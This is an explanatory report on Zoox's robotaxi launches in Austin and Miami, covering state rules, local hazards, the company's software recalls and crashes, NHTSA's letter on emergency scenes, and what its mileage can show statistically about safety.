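Zoox has also been building local support, reportedly working with more than 40 San Francisco organisations, including disability groups, neighbourhood groups and safety advocates. Similar groups wrote many of the letters backing Waymo, so these relationships could help when Zoox applies to charge fares. But they are not endorsements. LightHouse for the Blind, which Zoox counts as a partner, wrote in support of Waymo twice in 2026.

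## Austin and Miami: the launches and the state rules

Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi has driven in Austin and Miami since the spring of 2026. In early December, though, Zoox still appeared to be giving free rides only to its employees and their families and friends in both cities. State law does not explain the delay, because Texas requires much less than California before a company can charge for driverless rides, and Florida requires even less.

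### Who can ride

Zoox sent its retrofitted test fleet to both cities in 2024, according to a company timeline from Zoox (2026). It has since gone about halfway through its usual sequence:

| Stage | Austin | Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted test fleet | Mid-2024 | Mid-2024 |
| Purpose-built vehicle | Late March 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Employees, families and friends | Due to start the same week | Probably by early August 2026 |
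| Explorers | Promised for 2026; no sign of them by late November | Promised for 2026; no sign of them by late November |
| Anyone with the app | No date | No date |
| Fares | No date | No date |

The Austin dates are firmer than the Miami ones. FOX 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* reported in March that employee rides would start that week, and Audacy's *More autonomous vehicles headed to Austin streets* also said the vehicles were expected within days. For Miami, Refresh Miami's *Zoox to begin testing robotaxi service in Miami and Austin* mentioned only a spring start. By early August, Axios was including Miami in Zoox's rider total, so rides there had presumably begun.

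Zoox began in a small part of each city. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International listed the Austin areas as downtown, West and East Sixth, the Rainey Street district, East Cesar Chavez and Riverside. These districts are central, and Sixth and Rainey are popular for nightlife. In Miami, Zoox said only that it had picked a "high-demand ride-hailing area near the water", which could describe Brickell, Edgewater or South Beach. It planned to expand in both cities as testing progressed, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

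Reports over the summer disagreed about who could ride. On 3 July, Park (2026) wrote in *Zoox Refreshes Its Robotaxi Ahead of Commercial Launch* that Zoox operated a free service in San Francisco, Las Vegas, Austin and Miami. Five weeks later, the Miami radio station Hits 97.3 said in *No Steering Wheel. No Brake Pedals* (2026) that listeners might not be getting into a driverless ride there "just yet". That was wrong about driverless rides in general, because Waymo had been open to anyone in Miami since April, but it was probably right about Zoox. Park's description was accurate in a narrow sense, because employees and their guests ride free and count towards the rider total, but it could have misled readers who took it to mean that they could ride too.

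The best evidence for December is two accounts published in November. Herger listed Austin and Miami as still testing. On 25 November Hall wrote that the vehicle "began driving" in both cities earlier in the year, and contrasted this with the paid public service in Las Vegas and the early rider programme in San Francisco. If Explorers had been riding in Austin, Hall would probably have mentioned it. Neither account rules out an unannounced start, and Zoox could still admit a first group before the end of the year.

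In a March press release reprinted by CleanTechnica, Zoox promised to welcome Explorers in both cities "later this year" and to open a waitlist in Austin "soon". Dnistran, in *Zoox Is The Latest Robotaxi Company Targeting Austin, Texas*, expected waitlists in both cities. With only a few weeks of 2026 left, Zoox looks likely to miss even its own, narrower target.

The target was ambitious because it allowed only nine months in Austin. In San Francisco, the first Explorers rode a year after the purpose-built vehicle arrived. In Las Vegas, public rides began about two years after the vehicle first drove on public roads, which Zoox dates to 2023. At San Francisco's pace, Explorers would start riding in Austin around the end of March 2027 and in Miami a little later. This is a guess based on one city, but it fits Zoox's newer plans, which put Explorers in Atlanta and a waitlist in Los Angeles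 in 2027.

### Texas: a signed statement and a plan for emergency crews

Until 2025, Texas barred state agencies and cities from making rules specifically for self-driving vehicles. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed that year, kept the ban on city rules but allowed state regulation. A company now needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV) to carry passengers or goods "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" without a human driver.

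The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but its authorization requirement became enforceable only on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Zoox brought its vehicle to Austin two months before the state could penalise it for lacking authorization.

An applicant must state in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws;
- has a recording device;
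- has an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a safe stop, if the ADS fails;
- has a valid registration and title;
- carries the required insurance.

The Texas DMV checks that the application is complete and must then approve it. It does not test the driving, require a safety case, or ask for a record of test miles as California does. The authorization is free and never expires, but the company must report any important change to what it submitted within 30 days. In effect, Texas relies on the company's own statements about safety but can act later.

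The applicant must also certify that it has given a plan for emergency crews to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which includes the state police. The plan must explain how to reach a fleet support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating. It must also explain how to tell whether the ADS is engaged, and how to move the vehicle off the road and tow it. The instructions for moving and towing matter more for Zoox than for most applicants because nobody can drive its vehicle from inside.

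Texas applies its ride-hailing insurance rules to robotaxis. The rules require $1 million of liability coverage per incident during a trip and much less while the car waits for a request. Nevada requires at least $1.5 million per crash.

The statement on federal law is awkward for Zoox, which spent three years in dispute with NHTSA over a similar one. That clause of S.B. 2807 does not specify how to treat a vehicle with a federal exemption, but a small change in its wording helps Zoox. The old law required an ADS to comply with federal law "and" the federal safety standards, which could suggest two separate tests. The new one requires compliance with federal law, "including" those standards. Because an exemption is part of federal law, a vehicle that follows the terms of its exemption should comply. The clause also refers to the ADS rather than the whole vehicle, and no federal safety standard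 yet covers how an ADS drives. A court could still read the clause more strictly, but Zoox's position in Texas looks sound.

Texas law bars a city from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on how a self-driving vehicle operates. Austin therefore cannot require Zoox to get a city license, limit its fleet or ban it from Rainey Street on Saturday nights. The city can presumably still close a street to all traffic, and its police can enforce traffic law. State agencies have more freedom to regulate than under the old law, but their rules may not discriminate against self-driving vehicles.

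#### How Texas can stop a service

Operating commercially without an authorization is a Class B misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. Once a company is authorized, it receives any traffic tickets, because there is no driver.

Taking away an authorization is a slow process. The Texas DMV must first find that a vehicle is not in safe operating condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company does not fix it, the department issues a decision, which the company has ten days to challenge. The department has another ten days for its review, and the suspension begins only when that review ends. The company can then request a hearing, and if the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization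 back.

The state may suspend an authorization immediately if the company fails to update its documents, but a dangerous driving fault would go through the longer procedure. The federal regulator's power to halt the whole fleet is therefore the more useful safeguard in an emergency.

The public can report dangerous robotaxis through an online complaint process, which the Texas DMV announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But the department has warned that it is unlikely to act unless there is a risk of serious injury or death. The police would handle a robotaxi that regularly blocks a bus lane.

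#### Is Zoox on the list?

The Texas DMV keeps an online register of authorized operators. EVMagz reported that the register listed Tesla Robotaxi, LLC on 28 May, the first day of enforcement. Whether Zoox is authorized is unconfirmed, and its presence on Austin's streets does not prove that it is.

Zoox could argue that free rides for employees are tests and so do not need the authorization, but the legal wording makes that argument risky. "In furtherance of a commercial enterprise" is broader than "for payment", and these rides are meant to prepare for a commercial service. Zoox has good reason to apply because there is no fee, and operating without a required authorization is an offence for each day it continues. It will almost certainly need the authorization before it opens the service to the public.

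Texas treats a company that charges for self-driving rides through an app as a ride-hailing company, so it also needs a permit from a second agency, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The law lets an existing permit holder use another company's robotaxis under contract, so Zoox could carry paying passengers in Austin through a company such as Uber without getting its own ride-hailing permit. Zoox's current agreement with Uber, however, names only Las Vegas and Los Angeles.

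### Florida: almost nothing to apply for

Florida settled most of these questions in 2019 with House Bill 311. The law allows a fully autonomous vehicle to drive with nobody in it and treats the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. It did not create an authorization like the one in Texas, so a company does not have to sign equivalent statements before it starts.

Florida requires the vehicle to be able to obey traffic law and to reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails. While carrying a passenger or waiting for a request, the vehicle must have at least $1 million of liability insurance, plus the no-fault injury cover that Florida requires of ordinary drivers. Texas does not apply the $1 million minimum to the waiting period.

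Florida's rules also address federal exemptions more clearly. A car must carry a federal certification label where federal law requires one, and the label must refer to any exemption. A vehicle like Zoox's, which departs from some federal standards with NHTSA's permission, therefore plainly fits the state's rules.

House Bill 311's weak point is emergencies, because it did not require companies to file a plan for police and fire crews. Zoox has written a guide for them anyway, and its federal conditions require trained remote staff to be available at all times. The gap therefore matters less for Zoox than it might for a company with a compliant car and no such conditions.

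Cities and counties in Florida cannot tax self-driving vehicles, charge them fees or impose for-hire rules on them. Airports and seaports can still charge fees in line with what similar services pay, and they can decide where the cars wait and pick people up. Miami-Dade County therefore has less control over Zoox at its airport than Clark County has in Las Vegas, where the airport can set almost any condition.

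Zoox has so few state requirements to meet that the wait in both cities must come mainly from the company itself or from NHTSA, whose authorization determines where the vehicles may operate. Zoox may want more testing before it carries the public, or it may prefer to put its scarce vehicles in Las Vegas. Its choice of cities suggests that the second reason is at least part of the explanation, since an extra vehicle could collect fares on the Strip but would carry employees for free in Austin.

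### Floods, crowds and drawbridges

Central Texas floods quickly because rain runs off its steep, rocky ground into the creeks. One of them, Waller Creek, flows through downtown Austin and reaches the river beside Rainey Street, inside Zoox's first operating area. A tunnel now diverts much of the creek's floodwater, but water can still collect in underpasses and low streets during heavy storms.

A flooded street is difficult for a robotaxi's sensors. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the vehicle, so lidar may get little back, and the pulses that do return from the surface don't show how deep the water is. The ADS can infer the depth by comparing the height of the water's surface with the height of the road on a detailed map, but only if it recognises the surface as water and has located itself accurately. A foot of fast-moving water can sweep many cars away, so the safe choice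 is to stop well before the edge.

The federal ban on driving in bad weather reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because Zoox still has to spot a flooded street or withdraw its vehicles before a storm arrives.

Zoox will probably lose more business to the rule in Miami, where summer afternoon thunderstorms are common and can build up within an hour. People want a car most when it starts to rain, which is when Zoox may have to stop taking requests. It also has to deal with the passengers already on board. Some low-lying streets near the bay also flood at the highest autumn tides, sometimes under a clear sky, so Zoox cannot rely on a weather forecast alone to decide where it can drive.

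Miami's drawbridges present a different problem. Brickell Avenue crosses the Miami River on a drawbridge between downtown and the Brickell financial district, and traffic waits for several minutes when the bridge opens for a boat. The ADS has to recognise the warning lights and the barrier, and stay in the queue rather than treat the delay as a blocked road. If it looks for another route, it needs data on whether the next bridge is also raised. Zoox's vehicles may not face this problem yet, depending on which part of the waterfront the company chose.

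In Austin, Zoox has to handle crowds. South by Southwest in March and the Austin City Limits festival in October draw large numbers of visitors, and the bars on Sixth Street and Rainey Street are busy even on ordinary weekends. People step into the road between cars, and police may direct traffic by hand or close a street that the map shows as open. Zoox has handled event crowds in Las Vegas, but there it uses set pickup points, often on hotel property, while Sixth Street has far fewer places to pull off the road.

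Interstate 35 also runs between downtown and the eastern districts in Zoox's area, and the state is rebuilding it. Zoox's vehicles can cross the highway but not travel along it, because the federal exemption restricts them to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or lower, as Entrepreneur's *Amazon's New Robotaxi Looks Like a Toaster and Has No Steering Wheel* reported. The construction changes lanes and crossings around the highway, so Zoox will have to update its map often.

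Very little public evidence shows how well the vehicle handles any of this. The August mileage and rider totals combine Austin and Miami with Las Vegas and San Francisco. S.B. 2807 does not require regular reports of trips, miles or stoppages like those California collects. Zoox sends reports to NHTSA, but the public cannot use them to compare a wet month in Miami with a dry one in Las Vegas.

Two local reports describe Miami's driving conditions but give no test results. Axios' *Waymo debuts driverless taxis in Miami* (2025) attributed the city's popularity as a testing ground to its tropical weather and unpredictable driving conditions. Refresh Miami joked that Zoox's test cars had "no doubt" learned about sudden thunderstorms and the city's notorious drivers. The cars probably did learn from these conditions, but they had a safety driver ready to take over. Zoox chose Houston as a test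 city in September, partly because its streets flood, which suggests that it still wanted more practice with high water after two years in Austin and Miami.

### What riders can already buy

Waymo says anyone in Austin can get one of its driverless rides through the Uber app. Dnistran noted that Tesla was also offering rides there when Zoox's vehicle arrived. More companies are preparing to join them. The city's list of self-driving operators, which FOX 7 Austin published in March, included Volkswagen's ADMT, and some of the companies on it were still testing.

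Waymo's partnership with Uber makes Austin a harder market for Zoox than Las Vegas. Uber sends Zoox some of its customers in Las Vegas, but in Austin it sends customers who want a driverless car to Waymo, so for now Zoox would have to persuade people to download a separate app.

In Miami, Waymo has moved through the same stages much faster than Zoox. It was carrying employees without a driver in November 2025, and in January it began inviting members of the public from a list of nearly 10,000 residents. The initial service area was 60 square miles, including the Design District, Wynwood, Brickell and Coral Gables (Waymo, 2026). Hoodline's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Invade Miami Streets, From Brickell to the Beach* (2026) reported that bookings were open to everyone by 15 April. The process took about five months, less time than Zoox has so far spent on employee rides in Austin.

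The comparison is a little unfair to Zoox, because Waymo had already opened in several other cities and its cars did not need a federal exemption. But passengers in Miami have no reason to care about those differences. Waymo's service covers a large area, including beachside neighbourhoods, and its cars can use highways, which Zoox's vehicle cannot. Zoox does not yet offer the public a ride from Brickell to Coral Gables.

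Zoox may face another rival. Uber plans to start running Rivian robotaxis in Miami and San Francisco in 2028, and will invest up to $1.25 billion in the electric carmaker through 2031, according to the public radio station WLRN (2026). This would give Uber its own supply of driverless cars in Miami and reduce its need for Zoox's.

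## Recalls, crashes and what the safety data can show

Most of what the public knows about how Zoox's vehicles go wrong comes from the company's own recall filings. Zoox filed five between March 2025 and July 2026. All were software recalls, which are formal safety recalls remedied by updating the fleet's software. No vehicle had to visit a workshop, and there were no outside owners to notify.

A manufacturer must file a recall report when it decides that its product has a safety defect, even if no one has crashed. A company that recalls readily can therefore have more recalls than one with worse software, so the faults behind the recalls are more informative than the number of recalls.

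| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | What prompted it | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Braking hard without need | 258 | Federal investigation opened in May 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
| 1 May 2025 | Wrong prediction about a car edging out of a driveway | 270 | Crash in Las Vegas, 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | 270 | E-scooter collision in San Francisco, 8 May 2025 | 21 May 2025 |
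| 22 December 2025 | Crossing lane lines near junctions | 332 | Wide turn, 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| 8 July 2026 | Failing to detect heavy smoke | 105 | Fire scene, 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

The last recall covered only the purpose-built robotaxis, while the three before it also covered the retrofitted test fleet, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The drop from 332 vehicles to 105 therefore does not mean that the fleet shrank. As of early December 2026, the smoke recall appeared to be Zoox's latest, and no new federal investigation of its driving had come to light.

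### Hard braking, a driveway and a fallen rider

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Zoox's driving on 10 May 2024, after road users ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. The agency's closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concluded that Zoox had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist), and three caused an injury.

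Zoox acknowledged that its software might have reacted too cautiously in some situations and wrongly predicted a collision in others. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind as one trigger, which is when hard braking is most dangerous. Zoox finished updating its vehicles in November 2024 but did not file the recall until four months later. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, after Zoox submitted data showing that the update worked.

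Eight days later, an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that arose when a car moved slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. If the robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph, its software could overestimate the likelihood that the car would keep moving. The software planned a path based on that prediction, and by the time the prediction proved wrong, it was too late to avoid a crash.

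Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles after the collision. Two days later, after simulations confirmed that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, it restarted service in lower-speed areas. It reopened the remaining routes after the software update on 16 and 17 April.

The third recall followed a collision in San Francisco on 8 May. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary, empty robotaxi and fell next to it, and the robotaxi then started to move. It did not touch the fallen rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to the software, which could lose track of a person lying in certain positions close to the vehicle at speeds below 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph). Zoox again halted all driverless driving, this time for almost two weeks.

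That fault could have done far more harm than it did. California suspended Cruise after one of its cars struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

### Sixty-two lane crossings

On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a right turn too wide, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic, but nothing hit it. Zoox then searched its driving data for similar behaviour at or near junctions. By 5 December it had found 62 cases, about four a week, of a vehicle partly or fully crossing a lane line when it didn't need to, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

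Zoox reported no collisions. Crossing a line was dangerous when the vehicle stopped in front of the oncoming lane, because another driver might not notice it in time. Zoox did not say in the filing how many of the 62 cases involved such a stop.

Zoox found three causes: the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the planned route changed unexpectedly, and the vehicle manoeuvred clumsily to avoid blocking cross traffic. Zoox did not explain these further, but each could plausibly put a vehicle over the line. If the software mistakes a queue of waiting cars for parked ones, the vehicle may pull out around them. A late change of route can leave a vehicle in the wrong lane for its turn, and a vehicle with no room beyond a junction may swing out to clear the way.

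The crossings had several causes, so Zoox had to make several fixes. An update on 7 November addressed some of them, and Zoox developed and checked a second update between 8 and 18 December. Its Safety Committee, the internal group that decides on recalls, met on 16 December. All 332 vehicles in use on public roads had the new software by 19 December, 115 days after the wide turn.

Zoox began carrying the public during this period. It opened the Las Vegas service fifteen days after the wide turn and admitted the first Explorers in San Francisco eleven days after the partial fix. Zoox recorded a pause in driverless driving after both crashes in spring 2025, but it recorded no pause for this fault. Its passengers therefore rode for about three months in vehicles with a known fault that Zoox had not fully repaired.

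Zoox's decision to keep operating is defensible if most of the 62 crossings were brief and happened on empty roads. Zoox also discussed their frequency and severity with NHTSA throughout, and the agency could have demanded a halt. But the public has no breakdown of the crossings, so it can't check whether the decision was sound.

### The fire scene in Las Vegas

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and emergency crews had not yet put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote-assistance worker guided it backwards out of the scene, and the crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

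NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes these events but gives no location. Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* placed them in Las Vegas. A road with three through lanes also fits Las Vegas much better than San Francisco, which had been a possibility because of a garage fire in an alley there on the same day.

The demonstration exemption barred Zoox's vehicles from driving in smoke, but as with flooded streets, the rule can only work if the vehicle recognises the hazard.

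Zoox left the cause blank in its filing, so the public does not know why the software missed the smoke. One possible explanation is that radar passes through smoke fairly well. This helps a vehicle find objects behind the smoke, but radar alone may show a clear road. The software would then have to recognise the smoke from the cameras and lidar, and treat it as a reason to stay away.

Zoox told NHTSA about the event on 25 June. It reviewed its records for similar cases and found none. The Safety Committee decided on a recall on 7 July, and Zoox filed the first version of the recall report with NHTSA the next day, before the software was ready. In the meantime, it strengthened its existing measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. All 105 robotaxis had the update by 15 July, 25 days after the event.

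In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, Zoox said the update lets its robotaxis detect and respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations", which it has not specified. Thin smoke, smoke at night and steam from a burst pipe look different to a camera, and the update may not cover them all.

### Reported crashes and fault

The recall and investigation records describe six collisions, none of them fatal:

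| Collision | What the Zoox vehicle was doing | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Four in the hard-braking investigation | Braking hard | Three with an injury, one without |
| Las Vegas, 8 April 2025 | Driving at more than 40 mph towards a car edging out of a driveway | No injuries |
| San Francisco, 8 May 2025 | Standing still | Minor injuries |

These are the collisions that led to a recall, so they over-represent faults in Zoox's software. A full count would include crashes in which Zoox's vehicle was not at fault. NHTSA also collects reports of those under its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is driving or shortly after it stops.

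Whether a company must report a crash depends on what happened, regardless of who caused it. In June 2026, a fast-moving SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, swerved across two lanes and hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* shows that Waymo had to report the crash because the SUV's driver went to hospital. Anyone who judges Waymo by its number of reports would hold this crash against it.

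In the San Francisco scooter collision, the rider hit a stationary robotaxi, so Zoox appears blameless for the crash itself. But the collision exposed a fault that could have led the vehicle to run over a person on the ground. In the hard-braking cases, NHTSA found that Zoox's software had contributed to rear-end collisions, although people often blame the driver behind for such crashes.

The reports are also incomplete. One of the four hard-braking collisions did not meet the reporting criteria, and NHTSA learned of it only by asking Zoox for information. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, has proposed a law to collect more data. In *Rep. Mullin Proposes Bill to Help Evaluate Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), his office complained that NHTSA required some collision data but not other basic measures that the public would need to judge safety.

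A summary of the proposal from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office cites more than 3,000 crashes and 53 deaths between 2021 and mid-2025. That total also includes cars with driver-assistance features, in which a person is supposed to be driving, so it is of very little use for assessing robotaxi safety.

### NHTSA's letter on emergency crews

On 8 July 2026, the day Zoox filed its smoke recall, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every company developing driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of them interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare edge cases, and promised meetings with developers by the end of the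 month.

The letter has little legal force. It names no company and sets no performance standard, as the lawyer Kara Fischer pointed out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026). Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target, because it had driverless cars in eleven US cities and had been involved in several well-known incidents. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem when the article appeared in mid-July.

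Even so, Zoox's fire scene closely fits Morrison's description, and NHTSA had known about it for two weeks. Zoox's committee decided on the recall the day before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted the decision, although a Reuters story in Carrier Management presented the recall as following the letter. Zoox had, however, been discussing the event with NHTSA since late June and may have known what the agency thought.

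Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, responded in a Fox Business television interview on 10 August, the day paid rides began. She agreed with Morrison that emergency scenes are important and said of her industry, "We need to be regulated." She also described such events as "rare edge cases", a label Morrison had rejected a month earlier.

Morrison's view is more convincing, because a fleet that operates 21 hours a day in the middle of a large city will regularly encounter emergency crews, even if any single vehicle rarely encounters a fire. These encounters will become more frequent as the fleet grows.

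Zoox had a plan for emergency crews before the letter. Its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) includes a telephone number and instructions for moving a robotaxi off the road, putting out a fire in one and reaching the people inside. The plan is useful once the vehicle has stopped, but it does not help the vehicle recognise an emergency.

### The bill that followed

Mullin announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July. Rep. Kevin Mullin's office's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026) cited Morrison's letter, and San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief joined the announcement. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), a robotaxi company would have to:

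- answer a hotline for emergency crews within 30 seconds, at any hour;
- keep its vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official request, known as a geofence notice, which could last up to 72 hours and be renewed;
- give local agencies a response guide and a short rescue sheet before it starts driving there.

NHTSA would also have two years to write a minimum standard for how companies support emergency crews. Companies that broke the main requirements would face civil penalties, which the letter could not impose.

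GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) noted that California had required a 30-second hotline and emergency geofencing since 1 July. The bill's new duties would therefore matter less to Zoox in San Francisco than in Las Vegas, Austin and Miami. They would matter most in Florida, where state law requires no such plan.

The bill would probably not have prevented the June incident. A geofence notice works only after someone at the scene sends it, and the crews at the fire had not yet had time to put out cones. A notice could stop a second robotaxi from following the first one in, but in the first minutes of an emergency the vehicle has to detect the danger itself.

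Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, supports the bill but wants stricter standards in general. At the announcement, she argued that driverless cars should be compared with the best drivers, not the worst or the average, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*. KQED also reported that the bill contained no money for training emergency crews, which Mullin acknowledged. According to PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, the bill, H.R. 10033, had not moved beyond its introduction by late August.

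### What 3 million miles can prove

Qi Hommes, who oversees Zoox's safety case, told Axios in August that 3 million miles of real driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. Those miles justify more confidence in predictions about some outcomes than others.

Take deaths first. No death involving a Zoox robotaxi has come to light. Suppose that fatal crashes happen at random, at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is then e^(−r × m). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

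e^(−r × m) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ m, or about 3 ÷ m

With 3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is one per million miles, or 100 per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates that the US rate in 2024 was about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Zoox's record is therefore statistically compatible with a death rate about 80 times the national one.

This means that the record contains almost no information about deaths, not that the vehicles are likely to be that dangerous. At the ordinary US rate, a fleet would average 0.04 deaths in 3 million miles, and it would cover that distance without a death about 96% of the time. A fleet several times more dangerous than human drivers would very probably have no deaths over that distance either.

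Zoox would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to 1.2 per 100 million miles. Its total rose from nearly 2 million miles in March 2026 to just over 3 million in early August. At that pace, reaching 250 million would take about 90 years. A fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover the distance in less than three years.

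Zoox would need luck to drive 250 million miles without a death. Even if its vehicles were twice as safe as human drivers, they would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, and the chance of none would be only 22%. A single death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 395 million miles.

Less severe outcomes happen more often, so data on them can answer the question sooner. The table uses rounded national rates, with the injury and crash rates based on NHTSA's 2023 totals. The last column gives the distance Zoox would have to drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the national rate.

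| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 3 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2 | 0.04 | 250 million |
| Person injured | 75 | 2.3 | 4 million |
| Crash reported to police | 190 | 5.7 | 1.6 million |

Three million miles is already enough to make a useful comparison of crashes serious enough to report to the police. A fleet with the national crash rate would have one such crash or none over that distance only about 2% of the time, so if Zoox did, the result would be hard to attribute to luck. Anyone making the comparison would have to remove the trivial crashes from Zoox's reports, since companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention to the police.

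Reaching a conclusion about injuries will take a little longer. The scooter rider already counts as one injury, which raises the required mileage from 4 million to about 6.3 million, provided nobody else is hurt. Zoox could reach that mileage in late 2027 at its pace of spring and summer 2026, or earlier with a larger fleet.

Near misses accumulate fastest. Zoox found 62 lane crossings in about fourteen weeks, which is enough to show whether an update has reduced them. But nobody keeps a national count of how often human drivers cross a line near a junction, so the figure can't show whether Zoox drives better than a person.

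All these calculations overstate the strength of the data because they treat 3 million miles as a test of one driver. Zoox changes its software repeatedly, and miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the vehicle on the road today. National rates are also a rough benchmark for a fleet on slow city streets, where deaths are rarer per mile and minor collisions more common. Zoox adjusts for this by comparing itself with human drivers on similar roads, according to Axios.

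Zoox estimates its safety without first driving that many miles. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) explained that the company expresses its combined risk estimate as a predicted number of miles per collision, injury or death, and uses it to decide whether to approve new software. Real driving can already test the collision estimate, but the estimate for deaths has to rely on simulations and assumptions about how often crashes are fatal. Three million miles are too few to check those assumptions.

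### The insurance-institute study of Waymo

Waymo has driven far enough for a proper comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes from the federal reports with human drivers' crashes from state police databases. Because the two sources count different things, the study included only Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

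Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

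ConsumerAffairs (2026) listed Waymo's crash rates as 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is probably based on very few miles, because Waymo had barely begun operating there by the end of 2024. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautioned that San Francisco's smaller improvement might come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable rather than from worse driving.

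This is good evidence that a driverless car can crash less than people do in the places where it operates. It doesn't show much about deaths, because Waymo drove only about 50 million miles in the study. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national rate.

None of these percentages applies to Zoox. Waymo and Zoox write their own software and use different vehicles, sensors and operating areas, and the study ended before Zoox carried its first public passengers. Waymo also drove millions of miles with safety drivers before removing them, while Zoox relied more heavily on simulation. Injury rates depend on the cabin as well as the driving, and Zoox's cabin is unlike an ordinary car's.

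Rear-end collisions show why Waymo's safety results can't be applied to Zoox. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones, but in the same period NHTSA was investigating Zoox because its cars' sudden braking seemed to cause such crashes. Applying Waymo's 40% reduction to Zoox in 2024 would have missed the one fault that was injuring people at the time.

Zoox could make a similar study possible by publishing its miles by city, month and vehicle type along with its crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* argued in November 2025 that Zoox would need to be more open in this way to catch up with Waymo, which publishes detailed crash analysis.

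### Quick repairs and early deployment

Zoox's defenders can point to how it handled the two crashes in spring 2025. After each, it stopped its driverless vehicles, found the cause, tested a repair and updated the fleet, which took nine days the first time and thirteen the second. In an ordinary recall, owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Zoox also recalled every robotaxi after a single encounter with smoke in which nobody was hurt, which suggests a fairly low threshold for admitting a fault.

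Hommes's broader defence is that Zoox started with a small fleet and regularly compared its real performance with its predictions. On this view, finding faults on the road is part of the plan, and a small, slow fleet limits the harm while the company looks for them.

Critics see the same recalls as a sign that Zoox launched too early. eWeek's *Amazon's Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* called them repeated safety failures and described Waymo as more stable. That comparison is a bit generous to Waymo, which has recalled thousands of cars for driving into construction zones and has also had trouble with school buses.

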